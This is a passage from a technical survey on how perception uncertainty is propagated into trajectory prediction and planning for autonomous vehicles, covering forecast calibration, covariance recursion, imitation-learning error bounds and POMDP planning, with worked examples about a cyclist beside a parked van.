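The method builds on Trajectron++. Its calibration was tested by counting how many true positions fell inside the forecast's ellipses. If a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is correct, the two-standard-deviation ellipse should contain 86% of true positions. On recordings of pedestrians, looking 4.8 s ahead, it contained about 27% for Trajectron++ and 68% for the new method. The average error of the final position barely changed, from 1.13 m to 1.16 m.

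They ran the test on nuScenes vehicles twice, once with a filter tracking the human-labelled positions and once with a real detector and tracker working from raw lidar data. The table shows the results for predictions 3 s ahead, including those of a third model trained on the distance term without the log-likelihood.

| Input and model | Within 1 s.d. | Within 2 s.d. | Within 3 s.d. | Final error |
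|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Gaussian | 39% | 86% | 99% | |
| Labels, Trajectron++ | 27% | 45% | 53% | 2.34 m |
| Labels, new method | 40% | 57% | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Labels, distance term only | 77% | 95% | 99% | 2.28 m |
| Lidar, Trajectron++ | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Lidar, new method | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |
| Lidar, distance term only | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |

With real perception, Trajectron++ was badly overconfident. Its widest ellipse contained about a fifth of the true positions, when it should have contained nearly all of them. The new method did much better, but a third of the true positions still fell outside an ellipse that should miss 1%. A planner that treated these ellipses as accurate would leave too little room.

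The distance-only model came closest to the right coverage in the wider ellipses. However, its forecasts veered into neighbouring lanes and across pavements, which could make a planner brake for vehicles that were not in the car's way. A model can also learn only so much from the added term, because the tracker's covariance describes how well it can locate a vehicle it has already observed, while a forecast must also cover what the driver might do.

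### Passing on class probabilities

HAICU, the method in the class-uncertainty paper, has a simpler interface. Perception might describe an object as 60% car, 30% motorcycle and 10% pedestrian. HAICU appends these numbers to the object's position, velocity and acceleration at every time step, and the network learns how each mixture of classes tends to move. HAICU uses the same network and simple motion model for every object, because choosing a specialised model would require knowing the object's class.

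Such uncertainty is common. In a large dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, the most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of objects. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of these cases, so most were not brief flickers. Yet the dataset's class probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for objects whose label later changed. With so little uncertainty reported, HAICU did no better on this dataset than a version that received only the most likely class (their prediction errors 3 s ahead were 0.94 m and 0.95 m, respectively).

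Ivanovic and colleagues therefore collected a second dataset, PUP, of 1,637 ten-second scenes in Tokyo with unfiltered class probabilities. The error 3 s ahead on this dataset was 1.52 m for Trajectron++, 1.41 m for the top-class version and 1.35 m for HAICU. Nearly two thirds of HAICU's improvement over Trajectron++ came from the shared network, and the rest came from the probabilities. The probabilities also improved the log-likelihood by a statistically significant amount.

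PUP's probabilities may be underconfident, the opposite fault to Lyft's. Their average entropy for cars was 1.1 nats, about the same as an even split between three classes, yet the classifier's top choice was right 97% of the time on a separate labelled set from the same region. A predictor trained on the classifier's outputs can learn to compensate, but the same correction might be wrong for a replacement classifier.

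The interface also lets engineers test hypothetical inputs before the car drives anywhere. When the researchers assigned equal probability to every class for each object in a scene, the forecasts widened. When they set every object to "certainly a pedestrian", HAICU forecast that the cars would move at walking pace.

### Passing on doubt about the map

A camera-drawn map usually consists of lines, each defined by a series of points. In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) changed several mapping networks to output a spread for each point as well as its position. They used a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its training penalty grows in proportion to the error rather than the square of the error, so a few badly misplaced points have less influence, and training was more stable.

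The spreads were larger, as they should be, where parked cars hid the road edge, for pedestrian crossings at night and, for most of the networks, at greater distances. Gu and colleagues did not measure whether the spreads were calibrated, because that requires matching uncertain points to the true map.

They then gave two predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT, each map point's position, spread and class probabilities. Each predictor produced six possible paths. A prediction counted as a miss if the best path ended more than 2 m from the true position after 3 s. With one mapping network, HiVT's miss rate fell from 9.8% to 8.3%. Across four mapping networks, two predictors and three error measures, three of the 24 results got worse, all with DenseTNT. These measures score only the best of the six paths, so they do not show whether the predictor assigned sensible probabilities to the paths.

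The benefit is also less dependable than those averages suggest. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and found that map uncertainty raised DenseTNT's miss rate with three of the four mapping networks. The paper also sorted HiVT's results by how much the vehicle's rate of turning changed between the past 2 s and the next 2 s. Map uncertainty made the forecasts slightly worse in the steadiest group, which made up 52% of cases, but helped when the motion changed, for example on entering a bend. This makes sense, because a car's recent motion predicts a steady cruise well enough without a map.

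Zhang and colleagues ran one predictor with map uncertainty and one without, and trained a small network, called a gate, to weight the two forecasts. The gate gave the forecast made without map uncertainty an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise. They also replaced the separate spreads in the x and y directions with a full covariance matrix. If a kerb runs diagonally, an error along its length hardly matters, but an error across it misplaces the edge of the road. The matrix can describe an uncertainty ellipse tilted along the kerb, which two separate spreads cannot.

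The correlation mattered more than the choice of distribution. With either a Laplace or a Gaussian distribution, HiVT's final error was about 0.81 m when the directions were independent and 0.78 m to 0.79 m when they were correlated. A newer method, *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026), passes both positional and semantic map uncertainty to the same two predictors. In its published examples, forecasts that previously crossed the edge of the road now stay on it.

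### Uncertainty inside one network

End-to-end systems can carry uncertainty from camera images to the driving plan without a fixed interface between separately built modules. Three recent systems that do this were all tested on Navsim, a benchmark made from real driving recordings. Its scores run up to 100 and combine measures such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. In the standard test, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. A harder test, Navhard, adds a second stage with synthetic images from positions the car might have reached after the first. This pseudo closed-loop test shows how a planner handles unusual starting points, but the planner's actions still do not continuously affect what happens next.

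*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents each road user by its four corners and centre, and each map line by its points. It estimates the spread of a Laplace distribution for every point and mixes this information into the internal features that the planner receives. A gate then uses the current uncertainty to set the weight given to past observations or to the car's own recent motion.

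In an open-loop test on nuScenes, UniUncer reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.61 m to 0.57 m and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.07%. When Gao and colleagues added only uncertainty about road users, the plans came closer to the human's path, but the collision rate rose to 0.11%. Adding map uncertainty as well brought it down to 0.09%, and it fell below the original rate only after they added the gate. The pattern was similar on Navhard, where the score rose from 25.9 to 26.7 with uncertainty about road users and to 28.7 with the gate, but the collision measure improved only with the gate. Gao and colleagues did not test a gate without uncertainty, so some of the gate's benefit may come from better use of past information.

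SUPER-AD gives the planner a map of where it is safe to drive. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, divide the ground around the car into small cells and estimate a mean and a spread for each cell's class scores. The system draws random scores from these distributions, converts each draw to probabilities and averages them. A large spread pulls the average towards the middle. If p is the resulting probability that a cell is drivable and H is the entropy of p in bits, the cell's safety score is

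S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

For p = 0.9, H is 0.47 and the score is 0.71. For p = 0.6, H is 0.97 and the score is 0.50. The system weights each candidate path by the lowest score along it and discards paths that cross non-drivable cells. Since H depends only on p, the formula never changes which of two cells has the higher score. It only moves the scores of doubtful cells closer to 0.5, so the information about spread enters earlier, through the averaging.

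On a difficult subset of Navsim, with non-reactive traffic, a plain camera-based version scored 59.7. Adding the drivability map without its uncertainty raised the score to 66.6, and including the uncertainty raised it to 69.2. A further training term for lane-keeping brought the complete system to 69.7. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the map, and a smaller part from including its uncertainty.

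*Mimir* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the car's own goal point 4 s in the future. One network chooses the point and estimates the spread of a Laplace distribution around it, and a second network plans the path. Before the goal reaches the planner, the system multiplies the scene features at that point by a weight calculated from the spread, so that training can teach the planner to rely less on an uncertain goal.

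Mimir scored 89.3 on the standard non-reactive Navsim test, against 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, the planner it builds on. On Navhard, DiffusionDrive scored 28.9. Adding goal points raised this to 31.1, and adding a Gaussian spread left it at 31.1 and made training unstable. A Laplace spread raised it to 33.3, and a method for projecting the goal point forward between updates raised it to 34.6. DiffusionDrive's score differs between the UniUncer and Mimir papers, so the two systems' final scores can't be compared fairly.

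These results show faint signs of caution. In Navhard's second stage, UniUncer's progress score fell from 86.5 to 85.2 while its score for avoiding imminent collisions rose from 75.6 to 78.6. When Xing and colleagues added the Laplace spread to Mimir, progress fell from 86.4 to 86.0 and the collision-time score rose from 75.9 to 77.0. Adding uncertainty to the lane-keeping version of SUPER-AD had a similar effect. The changes are small. In all three systems, uncertainty mainly changes which information or path the planner favours, and none has a rule that slows the car when uncertainty rises.

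### Readable interfaces and learned features

Engineers can check an explicit interface against reality. Counting how often true positions fell inside its ellipses revealed how overconfident Trajectron++ was, and changing HAICU's class probabilities showed how it used them. But someone must decide in advance what the interface can represent. Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to wait behind the van or to swing out around it. A single Gaussian would put its centre between the two positions, where the cyclist is unlikely to be. Several weighted Gaussians can represent both options, but the next module must be able to accept them.

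Learned features have no such fixed form. Zhang and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of the two approaches, using one mapping network and the predictor HiVT. When HiVT received no uncertainty information, the final error was 0.84 m. It fell to 0.78 m with explicit covariances, and to 0.74 m when HiVT instead received the mapping network's internal features. Adding the gate to the covariances also gave 0.74 m, and combining the internal features with explicit uncertainty gave 0.70 m. The features seem to carry useful information that the covariances omit, but they do not make explicit uncertainty redundant.

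It is harder to verify how a planner uses such features. An engineer can read UniUncer's or Mimir's spreads, but they affect the plan through further learned layers. Mimir's formula doesn't guarantee that a wider spread lowers the weight on the goal point. The model has to learn that relationship in training, and it might not hold in an unfamiliar scene. SUPER-AD's score is easier to inspect because anyone can calculate how a given probability changes a path's weight, although a network produces the probability.

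Neither design recovers uncertainty that perception did not estimate. UniUncer and SUPER-AD model only aleatoric uncertainty, and both papers leave uncertainty about the model itself to future work. If the detector is wrong about the canopied cargo bicycle but reports high confidence, a better interface will still pass that high confidence to the planner.

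## How uncertainty grows over the planning horizon

A perception system estimates the scene at one moment, but the planner needs a forecast of where the cyclist will be up to 8 s later. Over that time, a small error in speed may become a large error in position. How much the error grows depends on the kind of error and on whether the forecast allows for what the car will sense and do in the meantime.

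### The covariance recursion

Take a cyclist riding along the road, described by a position and a speed. Over a time step Δt, the simplest model of the motion is

new position = position + Δt × speed + noise

new speed = speed + noise

In matrix form this is x′ = A x + w, where x holds the position and speed, w is the random disturbance, and A is the matrix with rows (1, Δt) and (0, 1). The car has only an estimate of x, and without a new measurement its best prediction of x′ is A times that estimate. Subtracting this prediction from the true x′ gives the new error, e′ = A e + w, where e is the error in the estimate of x.

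The covariance P is the average of the error multiplied by its own transpose, eeᵀ. Multiplying out e′e′ᵀ gives A eeᵀ Aᵀ, wwᵀ and two cross terms that contain both e and w. The cross terms average to zero if the disturbance has a mean of zero and is independent of the present error. With Q for the covariance of the disturbance, what remains is

P′ = A P Aᵀ + Q

The textbook *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) gives this as the prediction step of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter alternates between this step and an update from a new measurement. To forecast further ahead, the software repeats the prediction step without the updates.

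For the cyclist's position, the matrix formula becomes

new position variance = position variance + 2Δt × covariance of position and speed + Δt² × speed variance + noise

Särkkä and Svensson also derive the noise for a vehicle pushed by random forces. If the acceleration is random with density q, each step of length Δt adds qΔt³/3 to the position variance, qΔt to the speed variance and qΔt²/2 to the covariance between them. A density of 0.5 m²/s³ adds 0.5 m²/s² to the speed variance every second.

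### The cyclist over eight seconds

Suppose the tracker's estimates of the cyclist's position and speed have standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.5 m/s, the two errors are unrelated, and q is 0.5 m²/s³. The table shows the results of running the recursion in one-second steps.

| Time | Speed variance (m²/s²) | Covariance (m²/s) | Position variance (m²) | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.3 m |
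| 1 s | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.7 m |
| 2 s | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.42 | 1.6 m |
| 3 s | 1.75 | 3.00 | 6.84 | 2.6 m |
| 8 s | 4.25 | 18.00 | 101.42 | 10.1 m |

The step from 2 s to 3 s, for example, is 2.42 + 2 × 1.50 + 1.25 + 0.17 = 6.84. Adding up all the steps gives a formula for any time t:

position variance = 0.3² + 0.5² t² + 0.5 t³/3

At 3 s the three terms are 0.09, 2.25 and 4.5. At 8 s they are 0.09, 16 and 85.3, so about 84% of the variance comes from what the cyclist might do after the forecast begins. A perfect sensor would reduce the spread at 8 s only from 10.1 m to 9.2 m.

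The model probably overstates the uncertainty at that range. It puts no limit on how far the speed can drift, so it gives a cyclist who starts at 4 m/s about a 3% chance of riding backwards 8 s later. Real cyclists tend to stay near a preferred speed and follow the road. A motion model that accounted for this would give a narrower forecast from the same starting estimate.

### Errors that repeat

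If an engineer kept only the variances and set the covariance to zero after each step, the spread at 3 s would be 1.7 m instead of 2.6 m. A cyclist who is faster than estimated gets further ahead of the forecast at every step, and the covariance term accounts for this growing error.

A more extreme case has no random acceleration. If the speed estimate is wrong by a fixed 0.5 m/s, the position estimate is wrong by 0.5 × 8 = 4 m after 8 s. If the error is instead just as large but independent in each tenth of a second, each step shifts the position estimate by about 0.05 m in a random direction, and the shifts largely cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so after 80 steps the spread is 0.05 × √80 ≈ 0.45 m, about a ninth of the 4 m error.

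Even that figure depends on the length of the time step, which is arbitrary. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the same calculation gives 0.14 m, although nothing on the road has changed. If the forecast narrows whenever the software uses shorter steps, the software may be treating a lasting error as new noise at each step.

Errors from gaps in a model's learning usually behave like the fixed error. If a predictor was not trained on electric cargo bicycles and underestimates how fast they pull away, it will repeat that mistake from one frame to the next. Adding an ensemble's variance to Q at every step would treat the mistake as a new, independent error each time, making the long-range forecast far too narrow. Including the unknown quantity in the state, as the recursion already does with speed, avoids this. Särkkä and Svensson point out that a model's fixed parameters can always be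 included in the state.

How long an error persists is a separate question from whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, though. Whether this cyclist will swing out around the van may be effectively random to the car, but the cyclist's decision, once made, affects the next several seconds. A predictor may also model cargo bicycles poorly, but that may stop mattering once the rider reaches a steady speed. Many real errors fall somewhere between staying fixed over the whole horizon and being independent at each time step.

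### Curved paths and learned models

The recursion is exact only when the next state is a linear function of the current one. Turning makes that function nonlinear. Suppose a cyclist rides at a steady 5 m/s for 8 s, covering 40 m, and the car's estimate of the cyclist's direction has a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (about 17°). The possible end points lie on an arc.

Linearisation replaces the arc with its tangent by using the slope of the motion equations at the best estimate in place of A. It puts the average end point 40 m ahead, with a spread of 12 m sideways and none lengthways. The correct figures are 38.2 m ahead, 11.5 m sideways and 2.4 m lengthways. The sideways spread is accurate enough for most purposes, but a planner using the linearised figures would wrongly treat the cyclist's distance along the road as certain.

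The sigma-point method avoids the tangent approximation by picking a few representative starting states, running each through the full equations, and computing a weighted mean and covariance of the results. Three headings are enough here: straight ahead, with a weight of 2/3, and about 30° to either side, with a weight of 1/6 each. The end points are 40 m, 34.7 m and 34.7 m ahead. Their weighted mean is 38.2 m, with spreads of 11.5 m sideways and 2.5 m lengthways. These results are almost exactly right and take only three calculations.

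A learned predictor can use the same method. The forecaster that Ivanovic and colleagues built on Trajectron++ outputs a distribution over accelerations and steering rates, then passes it through linearised equations of motion to get a distribution over positions. This keeps the forecasts physically possible. But the tracker's covariance does not enter those equations directly, so its effect on the forecasts depends on the extra training term.

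Linearisation and sigma points both reduce the result to a mean and a covariance, which misrepresents a cyclist who will either wait behind the van or swing out around it. Particles can represent both possibilities. The software draws many possible starting states, moves each forward with its own random disturbances, and uses the resulting cloud as the forecast. This requires a lot of computation because each particle needs its own run of the model.

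An ensemble adds a choice about which model moves each particle. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested two ways of making this choice in a system called PETS. It used 20 particles and five networks, each network trained on a different random resample of the data. TS1 randomly assigns each particle a network at every time step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole forecast.

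Whether each particle keeps one model or keeps switching determines whether the forecast treats the models' disagreement as persistent or independent error. Suppose five models misjudge the cyclist's speed by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s, and nothing else is uncertain. If each particle keeps its model for 8 s, the particles end up at −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 m from the middle, a spread (standard deviation) of 5.7 m. If the particles switch models at random every tenth of a second, the errors mostly cancel and the spread is 0.6 m. The wider forecast represents the uncertainty better, because only one of the five models can be right about this cyclist, and which one it is does not change from moment to moment.

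Because each particle keeps its network, TS∞ also lets the software split the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts at every future moment. Shao and colleagues use a related design for traffic, in which the planner receives every ensemble member's predicted trajectories rather than a single merged forecast.

In PETS's own experiments on simulated robots, such as a running half-cheetah and a robot arm, however, the method of carrying uncertainty forward made little difference. Performance depended much more on the model: ensembles of networks that output a variance did best, and a single network that did not output a variance did worst. Refitting one Gaussian to the particles at every step worked on simple tasks but was unreliable on the half-cheetah. These results may not carry over to driving safety. PETS chose the actions with the highest average reward across the particles and replanned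 at every step, so a forecast that was too narrow did little harm. A planner that sets its safety margins from the forecast's spread would depend far more on that spread being right.

In a long forecast, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so a small mistake can lead the model to a state unlike anything in its training data. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance a network outputs for such states can be arbitrary.

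### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The car's own driving policy can go wrong in the same way. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert driver's actions from recordings. The expert rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. If the network makes a small steering error and the car drifts, the network receives input that was rare in its training data, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

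Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Let T be the number of decisions, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the network picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. Then over the whole drive

extra cost of cloning ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, out of a possible 100. To see where the square comes from, suppose the network errs once in a thousand steps in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first error. It has about a 10% chance of erring during the 100 steps, and if it errs early, it gets almost all of them wrong. On average, about five steps go wrong. If the network recovered after each error, the average would be 0.1.

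Corrective data can provide that recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a procedure called DAgger. The partly trained network drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and engineers add these examples to the training set and retrain. After enough rounds the network has practised on its own mistakes. If it disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations it meets itself, then

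extra cost with corrective data ≤ uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for cloning.

That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The two bounds define ε over different situations, and 0.001 may be much harder to achieve in situations created by the network's own mistakes than on an expert's smooth driving. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of training rounds that grows with T. In addition, u depends on the situation on the road. An expert can correct a 20 cm drift within a lane in about a second, which keeps u small. If the network has braked too late for a queue of stopped cars, no expert can undo the mistake, and u may be as large as T, in which case the bound no longer shows an advantage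 for corrective data.

Both figures are upper limits, and a policy may do much better than its limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the cloning bound as the smaller of T and εT², because the extra cost can never exceed T. At ten decisions a second and ε = 0.001, the two are equal at 100 s. For longer drives the bound is T, which doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

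Later work has narrowed the gap between the two methods in theory. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the negative log-likelihood as its training penalty. They assume that a single network makes every decision and can represent the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. For a given number of recorded drives, the guaranteed limit on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert then grows in proportion to T rather than T². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task. However, human drivers do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and for variable experts the limit again grows with T² unless mistakes can be corrected with little loss.

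Steering poses another difficulty because it is continuous. A network can exactly match an expert's choice among a few discrete moves, but it will always miss a steering angle by some small amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that if the policy is a smooth function that gives one action for each state, the resulting error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In outline, the proof sets up two possible systems that look the same in the recordings. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well on the recordings makes at least one of the two unstable.

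In the example Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles if left alone. Ordinary cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which samples its action from a learned distribution, drifted less, and it drifted less still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that committing to fairly short sequences of actions, called chunks, is enough to stop the error growing with the horizon in a stable system. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary cloning can avoid the problem if the recorded drives are varied enough to cover the states around the expert's usual path.

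A car with its steering wheel held straight isn't stable in the required sense. A heading error of 1° puts it 1.4 m to one side after 80 m, and nothing brings it back. The result on chunks is more relevant to a system in which the network outputs a short trajectory and a separate controller keeps the car on it. But committing to a chunk delays the policy's response to anything new. Eight actions at ten per second take 0.8 s, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 12 m.

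### Measurements and corrections along the way

A forecast made by repeating the prediction step describes a car that never looks again and never corrects its course. Real cars do both many times a second. Suppose random disturbances push the ego vehicle sideways by about 0.05 m in each tenth of a second. Without steering corrections, its spread after 8 s is 0.45 m and still growing. If the controller removes a fifth of the deviation at every step, the variance follows

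new variance = 0.8² × variance + 0.05²

and levels off at 0.0069 m², a spread of 0.08 m. If the push is always in the same direction, perhaps from a crosswind, the deviation reaches 4 m without corrections and levels off at 0.25 m with them. Feedback limits both kinds of error, though the persistent one leaves a larger offset.

That calculation assumes that the car knows its deviation exactly. Van den Berg, Abbeel and Goldberg (2011) drop this assumption in *LQG-MP*. Before a robot moves, their method predicts how its true and estimated deviations will change together along a planned path. It tracks both because the controller responds to the estimate, but whether the robot hits something depends on its true position. The method then gives the spread of likely deviations at every point on the path, taking future measurements and corrections into account. They used it to choose among 1,000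 candidate paths for a car-like robot and found that the best path could depend on which sensors the robot carried.

*Gaussian Belief Trees for Chance Constrained Asymptotically Optimal Motion Planning* (2022) divides this spread into two parts. Σ is the error the estimate will still have after the latest measurement. Λ is the spread of the estimates themselves, since nobody knows in advance what the sensors will report. With M for the reduction in variance that a measurement brings, the two parts follow

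Σ′ = A Σ Aᵀ + Q − M

Λ′ = (A − BK) Λ (A − BK)ᵀ + M

B describes how commands move the vehicle, and K describes how strongly the controller responds to a deviation. The measurement moves an amount M from one part of the spread to the other, so without a controller (K = 0) the sum of the two parts follows the original recursion, P′ = A P Aᵀ + Q. A measurement therefore reduces the total spread only if the controller acts on it.

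The car can observe the cyclist but not control where they go. Its current prediction of the cyclist's position at 3 s has a spread of 2.6 m, however good the sensors are. If the car then measures that position to within about 0.3 m, it can slow down or move over accordingly. A planner that fixes every action now must leave room for the whole 2.6 m, but one that accounts for later measurements can leave less if the car will still have time to respond.

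In a driving simulation in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), uncertainty about another car's forward speed kept growing when the planner forecast it without new measurements. Updating the estimate at each step soon made the uncertainty settle and produced a better trajectory. The planner in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions* (2023) goes further by working out in advance how the car will respond to different observations. In simulations and in a lane change with real hardware, this made the car markedly less conservative than planning a fixed sequence of commands.

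Many controllers use a cruder correction and stop the spread from growing after a set time. Zarrouki, Wang and Betz (2023), in *A Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with an Uncertainty Propagation Horizon*, applied this cap to a passenger car following a trajectory. Even under strong disturbances or wrong assumptions about the noise, the cap let the controller find plans that satisfied its safety limits in cases where it had found none without the cap.

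Research on racing cars uses a similar method. *Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates* (2025) restarts the covariance at every point on the track and lets it grow for a fixed number of steps, and treats that number as a critical design choice. A related 2026 paper, *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty*, says those steps should cover only the time that a disturbance acts before the driver corrects it.

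Learned models of a vehicle's motion have the same problem. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) trains a network to forecast a vehicle's state and covariance together, and finds that the spread at the end of the forecast is often too large for a controller that replans continually. Since the spread tends to rise with speed, using it unchanged would rule out fast driving and narrow gaps. The paper therefore adds feedback to the covariance recursion while the vehicle drives, and engineers set the feedback strengths by hand. It calls this a heuristic and does not claim that the result is a true estimate of the spread under feedback.

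Such shortcuts are reasonable for the vehicle's own deviations, which its controller can correct, and these papers apply them only there. They would be dangerous for other road users, because the car cannot steer them back onto their predicted paths. If the cyclist's spread stopped growing after 1 s, it would stay at 0.7 m, while the model gives 10.1 m at 8 s.

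## Planning over beliefs and the value of looking again

The cyclist beside the van may be about to pull out, and the car's cameras will have more evidence in half a second. A planner that takes this later evidence into account can choose an action that works whether or not the cyclist pulls out. The standard framework for such planning is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for solving POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence.

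### States, observations and beliefs

A POMDP consists of states, actions and observations, and three functions that connect them. In the simplest version of the cyclist's case, the two states are that the cyclist will pull out and that the cyclist will stay behind the van. The car's actions are to continue, ease off or brake. An observation is what perception reports after the next look, such as "pulling out" because the front wheel is turning. T gives the probability of each next state after each action, O gives the probability of each observation in each state, and C gives the cost of each action in each state.

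The car cannot observe the state directly, so its software keeps a belief and updates it with Bayes' rule. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, write the update after action a and observation z as

b′(s′) = η × O(s′, a, z) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the probability that the cyclist will pull out is 0.1, and a look is right 80% of the time. If the car's look gives the result "pulling out", the products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for pulling out and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for not pulling out, so the new probability is 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31. A second look with the same result raises it to 0.64, but only if the errors in the two looks are independent. If the camera misreads the same shadow both times, the second look adds no information.

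The best plan satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a belief through the values of the beliefs that may follow it. With costs instead of Ye and colleagues' rewards, it is

V(b) = min over a of [ Σ b(s) C(s, a) + γ Σ p(z | b, a) V(b′) ]

V(b) is the lowest expected total cost from belief b onwards. The first sum is the expected cost of the next action. The second averages over the observations that might follow, each of which leads to an updated belief b′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs a little less weight. Because the planner will have the observation before it chooses the following action, the equation includes the benefit of any useful information the first action brings.

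### What a second look is worth

In an invented example, a collision costs 500, braking now costs 20 in delay and discomfort, and easing off for half a second costs 2. Braking always prevents the collision, whether now or after easing off, and γ is 1 for simplicity.

Continuing has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 500 = 50, while braking has a penalty of 20. If the car eases off and looks again, its next choice depends on what it sees.

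| Second look | Chance of this result | New chance that the cyclist pulls out | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pulling out" | 0.26 | 0.31 | 154 | 20 |
| "Staying" | 0.74 | 0.027 | 13.5 | 20 |

The car should brake after the first result and continue after the second. The expected cost of easing off is therefore 2 + 0.26 × 20 + 0.74 × 13.5 ≈ 17.2, the lowest of the three actions. The second look lowers the expected cost by 4.8, from 20 to 15.2, which outweighs the 2 added by easing off. A planner using certainty equivalence would continue at full speed because "staying" is the more likely state.

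The calculation contains no penalty for uncertainty. The car eases off to gather information that may change its next action, so it does not ease off every time it is in doubt. With these costs, easing off is best when the probability of pulling out is between about 1.5% and 12.5%. Below that range the car should continue, and above it the car should brake at once, even at 50%, where its doubt is greatest.

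If another look is right less than about 76% of the time, braking immediately has a lower expected penalty than easing off. If the penalty for a collision is 5,000 instead of 500, the look is useless and the car should brake, because even a report of "staying" leaves too much risk to continue. Somebody has to choose these penalties or limit the probability of a collision directly with a chance constraint.

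### A shortcut that expects an answer

A common shortcut, QMDP, comes from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). It first computes the value of each action in each state as if the car could observe the state perfectly, which is much easier. It then averages those values, weighted by the current belief. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step.

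For the cyclist, QMDP gives easing off a cost of 2 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 4, because it assumes that the car will then brake only if the cyclist really is pulling out. The correct figure is 17.2. QMDP still picks the right action here, but it would pick the wrong one in fog so thick that a second look was no better than a coin toss. Easing off would then have a cost of 22, more than braking, but QMDP would still score it at 4. It would make the same assumption at the next step, so the car could keep easing off towards the cyclist without ever learning whether the cyclist was pulling out.

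QMDP also assigns no value to getting a better view. Suppose the car can ease off in its current position for a penalty of 2, or ease off while moving left for a penalty of 3. Observations are no better than chance from the current position but are correct 95% of the time from the left. The true expected total penalties are 22 for staying and 8.3 for moving left. QMDP estimates them as 4 and 5, so the car stays put.

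The optimism does less harm when information arrives at the same rate whatever the vehicle does. One example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the equipment that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. The US standards body RTCA published requirements for the airliner version in 2018. Engineers solve the decision problem in advance for a grid of relative positions and speeds, with a large penalty for a near-collision and small penalties for disturbing the pilots. In flight, the software looks up the penalty for each possible instruction in the states consistent with its sensor readings, then averages those penalties using its belief. This is essentially QMDP. New measurements of the other aircraft arrive about once a second whether the pilot climbs or descends, so the method loses little by ignoring differences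 in what each action would reveal. A car beside a parked van is different because its own movements determine what it can see.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

Nobody can solve the full equation for a realistic street. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, so researchers expect no efficient general method for solving it. Part of the difficulty is the number of states. Ten road users with three possible intentions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, before counting their positions, and a belief assigns a probability to every one. The other part is the number of possible histories. Three actions and ten possible observations at each of eight half-second steps give 30⁸, or about 660 billion, sequences.

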